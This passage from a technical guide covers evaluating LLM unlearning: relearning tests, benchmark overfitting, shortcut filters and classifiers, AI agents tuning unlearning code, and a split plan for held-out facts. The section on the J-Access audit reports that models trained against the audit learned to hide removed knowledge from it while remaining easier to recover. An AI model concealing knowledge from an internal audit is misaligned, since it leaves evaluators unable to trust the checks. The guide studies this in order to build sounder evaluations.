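JensUn++ had the lowest percentage on every model, but some knowledge clearly survived. When Peleg and colleagues used it to unlearn only the Challenger disaster and then fine-tuned the model, the model revealed 16% of the facts. When they left the word "Unfortunately" out of the refusal, it revealed 48%. This suggests that JensUn++ relies at least partly on suppression, since one word in a refusal should not matter so much if the facts are gone from the weights.

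Yoon and colleagues found that safety-training methods, which teach a model to refuse, were far more vulnerable to same-form relearning than unlearning methods. Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that a uniform refusal is easy to reverse. JensUn++ seems to resist relearning better than either the finding or the theory suggests, perhaps because it also trains the model to refuse partway through an answer. Nobody has yet isolated the reason, and the theory doesn't cover knowledge from original training.

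### Choosing data that are unrelated in form as well as topic

An evaluator who calls relearning data "unrelated" should have checked its form as well as its topic. The best way to tell their effects apart is to use several sets. Suppose the removed fact is the name of the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952:

| Relearning data | Example | Likely explanation if the name returns |
|---|---|---|
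| Same subject, different form | Questions about the genre Nikolai Abilov writes in | The subject links the data to the fact, or the data give the answer away |
| Different subject, same form | Requests for the names of authors born in other cities | Unlearning suppressed this form of question |
| Different subject and form | Encyclopaedia articles about volcanoes | The suppression was shallow enough for general training to lift |

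The evaluator should train on each set for the same number of steps, score the model at several points during training, and include the usual control models. If there is enough compute, the evaluator should try both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA restored TOFU names faster in Yoon and colleagues' tests, but they also used a learning rate 50 times higher for it.

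To show how closely the relearning data matches the form of the questions used for unlearning, the evaluator can report the average edit-distance similarity between them, with the score for filler text as a baseline. That measure misses reordered questions and shared formats. A person or language model should therefore also compare what information the questions supply and request, as in the search for rewordings, and whether they offer multiple-choice options. If the developer unlearned with questions in several forms, the same-form set needs examples of each.

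## Keeping the evaluation informative once methods are tuned against it

The checks so far cover a single use of an evaluation, but in practice a developer runs it many times, changing the unlearning method after each score and keeping whatever helped. Each round fits the method more closely to the evaluation's questions, so an overlap that hardly affected the first score can determine the final score.

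Part of this effect is luck. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings, each of which leaves one fact in five recoverable, with chance deciding which ones. On 25 development facts, a typical setting reveals five. But there is about a 94% probability that at least one of the 100 settings reveals no more than one, and the developer will choose that setting. It would still reveal about 20% of a separate set of facts. Held-out questions that reword the development questions would miss this and repeat the low score, because they test the same 25 facts.

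Besides luck, tuning can make a method look better than it is when held-out questions reword development questions. Suppose 20 of 100 held-out questions are such rewordings. Tuning has cut method A's leak rate to zero on the development questions and their rewordings, but A still leaks on 30% of the other 80 held-out questions, so its overall held-out leak rate is 24%. Untuned method B leaks on 26% of every kind of question. The benchmark ranks A first, although B leaks less on the 80 questions that aren't rewordings.

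### Methods fitted to the benchmark's questions

Every question-and-answer pair in TOFU was meant to contain the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues used this to build a filter that searches the question and the model's response for the names of the authors to be forgotten, and substitutes a refusal if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget question for TOFU's two smaller forget sets and 99.7% for the largest, where one pair gave only a surname. It blocked no retain questions, so by these scores it unlearns almost perfectly, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. It would also miss a question that describes one of these authors, such as Nikolai Abilov, if neither the question nor the response names him.

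ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget prompts, had a less obvious fault on WMDP. In its first version, the classifier was trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget documents. The testing software adds a topic header to each question. The retain topics often include the word "college", and the forget topics don't, so the classifier learned to sort questions by their headers. When Thaker and colleagues removed the header, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

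A separate test set helps only if researchers use it. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, has one, but Thaker and colleagues found papers that used scores on the training questions to claim that unlearning had worked.

Filters can be a sensible choice for a deployed system, but their developers need examples of the questions the system will face. If a benchmark has only one set of questions, the only examples available are the test questions themselves. WMDP's forget documents are a poor substitute. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, and it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from those questions.

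Thaker and colleagues then trained the classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. This cut the biology score to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's, and kept the virology score at 49.4%, compared with RMU's 25.9%. The two halves have the same format, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise an ordinary request for hazardous information. They recommend that benchmarks use several question formats and hold out some questions in formats developers haven't seen.

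### When software does the tuning

Automated search can try far more versions of a method than a person would. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter language model write loss functions for unlearning. Their system trains a model with each loss function and scores the result, weighting forgetting and general usefulness equally. It then prompts the language model to improve on the best candidates, given their full scores.

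On TOFU with ten authors to forget, the best loss function found by automated search beat established methods on most measures of forgetting and retention. The unlearned model's answers about those authors had a ROUGE-L score of 0.00 against the correct answers, while a model trained only on the retain data scored 0.39. The search therefore rewarded less overlap with the correct answers than a model that never had the knowledge would show. GradDiff also scored 0.00, so the problem predates automated search, but a search will optimise for such a target more thoroughly.

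In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six AI research agents a similar task. Each agent had three runs, and in each run it could rewrite the unlearning code for TOFU and test it 100 times. The agents saw only validation scores and could not edit the evaluation code. At the end, the system chose the version with the best validation score and ran it once on a test set.

The measure was −log₁₀(p), where p is TOFU's forget quality, so lower is better. The starting method, gradient ascent, scored 166.8. Zou and colleagues report each agent's gain as the share of that figure it eliminated:

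gain = (166.8 − final score) / 166.8

The average gains ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, but even a gain of 0.97 leaves a score of about 5, or a p-value of roughly 0.00001, so the test still easily distinguishes the model from a retain-only one. Reaching TOFU's p-value threshold of 0.05 takes a gain of 0.992. Only one of the 18 runs did so, with a gain of 0.993. The same agent averaged 0.83 over its three runs, so publishing only the best run would report a success that the agent did not repeat.

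Hiding the test scores from the agents guards against the simplest kind of overfitting. How much overfitting it prevents depends on how different the test questions are from the validation questions, and Zou and colleagues don't describe that difference for this task. They also didn't run a relearning test, so the gains could come from suppression.

### An internal audit, before and after training against it

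If unlearning methods have overfitted to the test questions, evaluators can look inside the model instead. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced J-Access, an audit that checks whether a model's internal activations still point to a removed answer that the model doesn't give.

A model normally converts activations into words only after its last layer. J-Access makes the conversion from middle layers, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each part of a later activation changes when each part of an earlier one changes. The lens averages this table over ordinary text:

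J = E[∂h(later layer) / ∂h(middle layer)]

Here h is an activation and E is the average. Multiplying a middle-layer activation by J estimates what the later layers would turn it into, and the model's usual output step then ranks every word or word fragment.

The audit asks questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. It leaves out any question where the model says the name, since an ordinary test would catch that. For the rest, it counts how often part of the name appears among the ten highest-ranked fragments at any of the chosen layers and positions. If A is that proportion, the score is

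J-Access = (A(unlearned) − A(retain-only)) / (A(original) − A(retain-only))

A score of 0 matches the retain-only model and a score of 1 matches the original, as with corrected recovery in a relearning test.

Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly available models that other researchers had made using eight methods to unlearn 20 TOFU authors. In 85% of them, the name was more accessible than in the retain-only model, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. The median score was 0.69, but scores varied widely by method. NPO models had a median of 0.00, and only 46% of them exceeded the retain-only level. Models trained by ordinary fine-tuning to reply "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, and all of them exceeded that level.

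Several checks suggest that the audit detects knowledge of these authors. The signal was absent for comparable authors the model had never seen, and it remained when Song and colleagues recalculated the lens for the unlearned models. The scores also agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which tests for surviving knowledge by transplanting activations between models.

To test whether the score predicts recovery, they fine-tuned selected models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. They gave the retain-only model the same fine-tuning. They then measured the rank correlation between score and recovery, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

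- **Speed of recovery.** The correlation between J-Access and the number of steps a model needed to recover was −0.70, so models with higher scores recovered faster.
- **Amount of recovery.** The correlation with the share of answers that returned, beyond any gain in the retain-only model, was +0.35. It was +0.45 among models made with the same method, and +0.71 when the audit looked for words from the answers as well as names.
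- **Models that had passed.** Among models with a forget quality above 0.01, the correlation with the amount of recovery was only +0.18. A developer is most likely to release one of these, so the audit is weakest where it would be most useful.

J-Access did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it would correctly identify the one that returned 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts and fine-tuning reopens it for all of them. This fits the finding that restoring one TOFU question form brings back many names.

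Finally, they added a penalty to the unlearning loss that directly lowers the J-Access score, and trained three models at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares these with models that UDS had rated as deeply or shallowly unlearned.

| Model | J-Access | UDS (higher is deeper) | Answers recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
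| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

Among models not trained against the audit, those with low audit scores showed little recovery. Adding the penalty lowered the score but increased recovery, and UDS barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the penalized models learned to hide the knowledge from the audit.

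The experiment used only three training runs per setting. The penalty also lowered the models' general usefulness from 0.53 to 0.47. The penalised score never fell below 0.55, so the result doesn't show that training can fake a score as low as 0.09. But a developer who used J-Access to choose among these three settings would have picked the one that recovered most. An evaluator should therefore keep at least one internal audit and one relearning test out of the tuning process.

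### How far held-out questions should be from the tuning data

Held-out questions also have to differ enough from the tuning questions, because otherwise a model can pass by suppressing familiar wordings, as RMU did with direct questions about the Challenger disaster. But if they differ too much, the results are hard to interpret. A correct answer may draw on knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove, and a wrong one may mean that the model can no longer handle that kind of question.

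Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, set the distance with two conditions. Their method writes new sentences that a model could learn from the forget set but that lie far from it in embedding space:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set to produce a second model.
2. Start from a forget sentence, have the original model continue it, and repeatedly rephrase the result. Each round pushes the embedding away from the forget set and favours words that became more probable in the second model.
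3. Keep a sentence only if the fine-tuning made it more probable by at least as much as it did for the bottom quarter of forget sentences. This is the evidence that the sentence is related to the forget set.
4. Of these, keep only sentences whose average distance to their 100 nearest forget sentences is more than 1.5 times the usual figure within the forget set. The original model must also find them about as fluent as forget sentences.

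Jia and colleagues applied NPO and RMU to three models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology documents. They then scored 100 of the new sentences and the forget set on seven measures of forgetting. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences usually looked less forgotten, but in nine of those 77 cases they looked more forgotten. The differences generally grew as they raised the distance multiplier from 1 to 2.

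The differences do not all show that knowledge from the forget set survived. They were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), but those models had also trained on fan fiction based on it, which was not in the forget set. A model could therefore have lost what it learned from the novel and still retained information about the characters and plot. The new sentences also came from the original model, and models tend to assign high probability to their own writing. Comparing the scores with those from before unlearning, or with those of a retain-only model, would separate these effects from poor forgetting.

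The two conditions are still useful for setting limits. For a question-and-answer test, the outer limit can require that the original model answers correctly and a retain-only model usually doesn't, which shows that the answer depends on the forget set. The inner limit can require that a held-out question is at least 1.5 times as far from the tuning questions as those questions usually are from their own nearest neighbours. With a small set, five neighbours are more practical than 100.

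The figure of 1.5 is arbitrary, so it is better to test at several distances. Question types are an easier scale to interpret than embeddings. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues tested 15 methods with questions that were rephrased, had a different subject, were reversed or needed one step of reasoning. Unlearned models could still recall answers to the rephrased questions, so even these, the nearest step on the scale, are worth keeping.

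Adding the distant questions to the unlearning data would spoil the test without removing much more knowledge, because a hundred difficult examples don't represent everything a model could learn from a novel. Jia and colleagues compare doing this to training on a validation set.

### A split plan for 100 facts

Suppose the forget set has 100 facts, four about each of 25 invented authors. The following plan keeps 40 of the facts for a final test.

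**1. The evaluator groups the facts before splitting them.** Each author's facts start as one group. The evaluator merges two groups if their facts come from the same source document, or if a fact in one helps to imply a fact in the other. For example, if two authors are sisters, a fact about their father's occupation in one group reveals the same fact in the other. With 25 authors and four facts each, merging five pairs of authors would leave 15 groups of four facts and five groups of eight.

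**2. Assign whole groups at random.** Draw separately from the large and small groups so that the parts have the planned sizes.

| Part | Groups | Facts | Question types | Fine-tuning data for relearning tests | When the developer sees scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 8 | 40 | Direct and reverse | School mathematics | After every run |
| Checking | 4 | 20 | Direct and reverse, in new wordings | Encyclopaedia articles | At most five times |
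| Final | 8 | 40 | All of these, plus indirect questions and questions about consequences | All of these, plus recipes and questions about other authors | Once, at the end |

**3. Reserving whole types of question and whole sources.** The developer should not see any indirect questions, even about the tuning facts, because a few examples would be enough to adapt a method to that type. Someone outside the development team should write the final questions. If an AI agent does the tuning, the questions should be stored where the agent can't read them. The internal audit should be reserved as well.

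**4. Freezing the method, then the model.** The developer hands over the code, the settings and the number of versions tried. The evaluator runs the code once on all 100 facts, using the same kinds of training question for each, and records a checksum of the resulting weights. No one opens the final questions before then. If the developer has to train the model, the evaluator can share the training questions for the final facts but not the test questions.

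**5. Evaluators should run the final tests only once.** They should first ask the model the final questions. Then they should fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each reserved source, and another copy on the tuning facts, and ask each copy the same questions again. The control models should get the same fine-tuning.

**6. Reporting the results by distance.** The invented results below show the number of facts revealed out of 40. The last column subtracts the retain-only model's score, as in corrected recovery.

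| Questions | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | Share of knowledge remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning facts, new wordings | 38 | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| Final facts, familiar question types | 38 | 0 | 3 | 8% |
| Final facts, indirect questions | 35 | 1 | 15 | 41% |
| Final facts, questions about consequences | 28 | 12 | 16 | 25% |

The method works almost as well on new facts as on the tuning facts, so the developer hasn't merely fitted it to particular authors. It does much worse on indirect questions, which suggests it mainly suppresses the question types used in training. The result in the last row is less certain, because the unlearned model revealed only four more facts than a model that never had the knowledge. Averaging the four rows would give a leak rate of 22% and hide the differences between them.

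Each row also needs retain questions of the same type, to check that a low leak rate doesn't just reflect damage.

Forty facts in eight groups give a rough estimate. If the correlation between facts in the same group is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 12 independent facts. A leak rate of 20% would have a standard error of more than 11 percentage points, compared with 6 if the facts were independent. Adding authors would improve the estimate more than adding facts about the same authors.

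The developer will probably want to use the final results to improve the method. That is reasonable, but it turns the final set into tuning data, so testing the next version requires new groups of facts and at least one new type of question.
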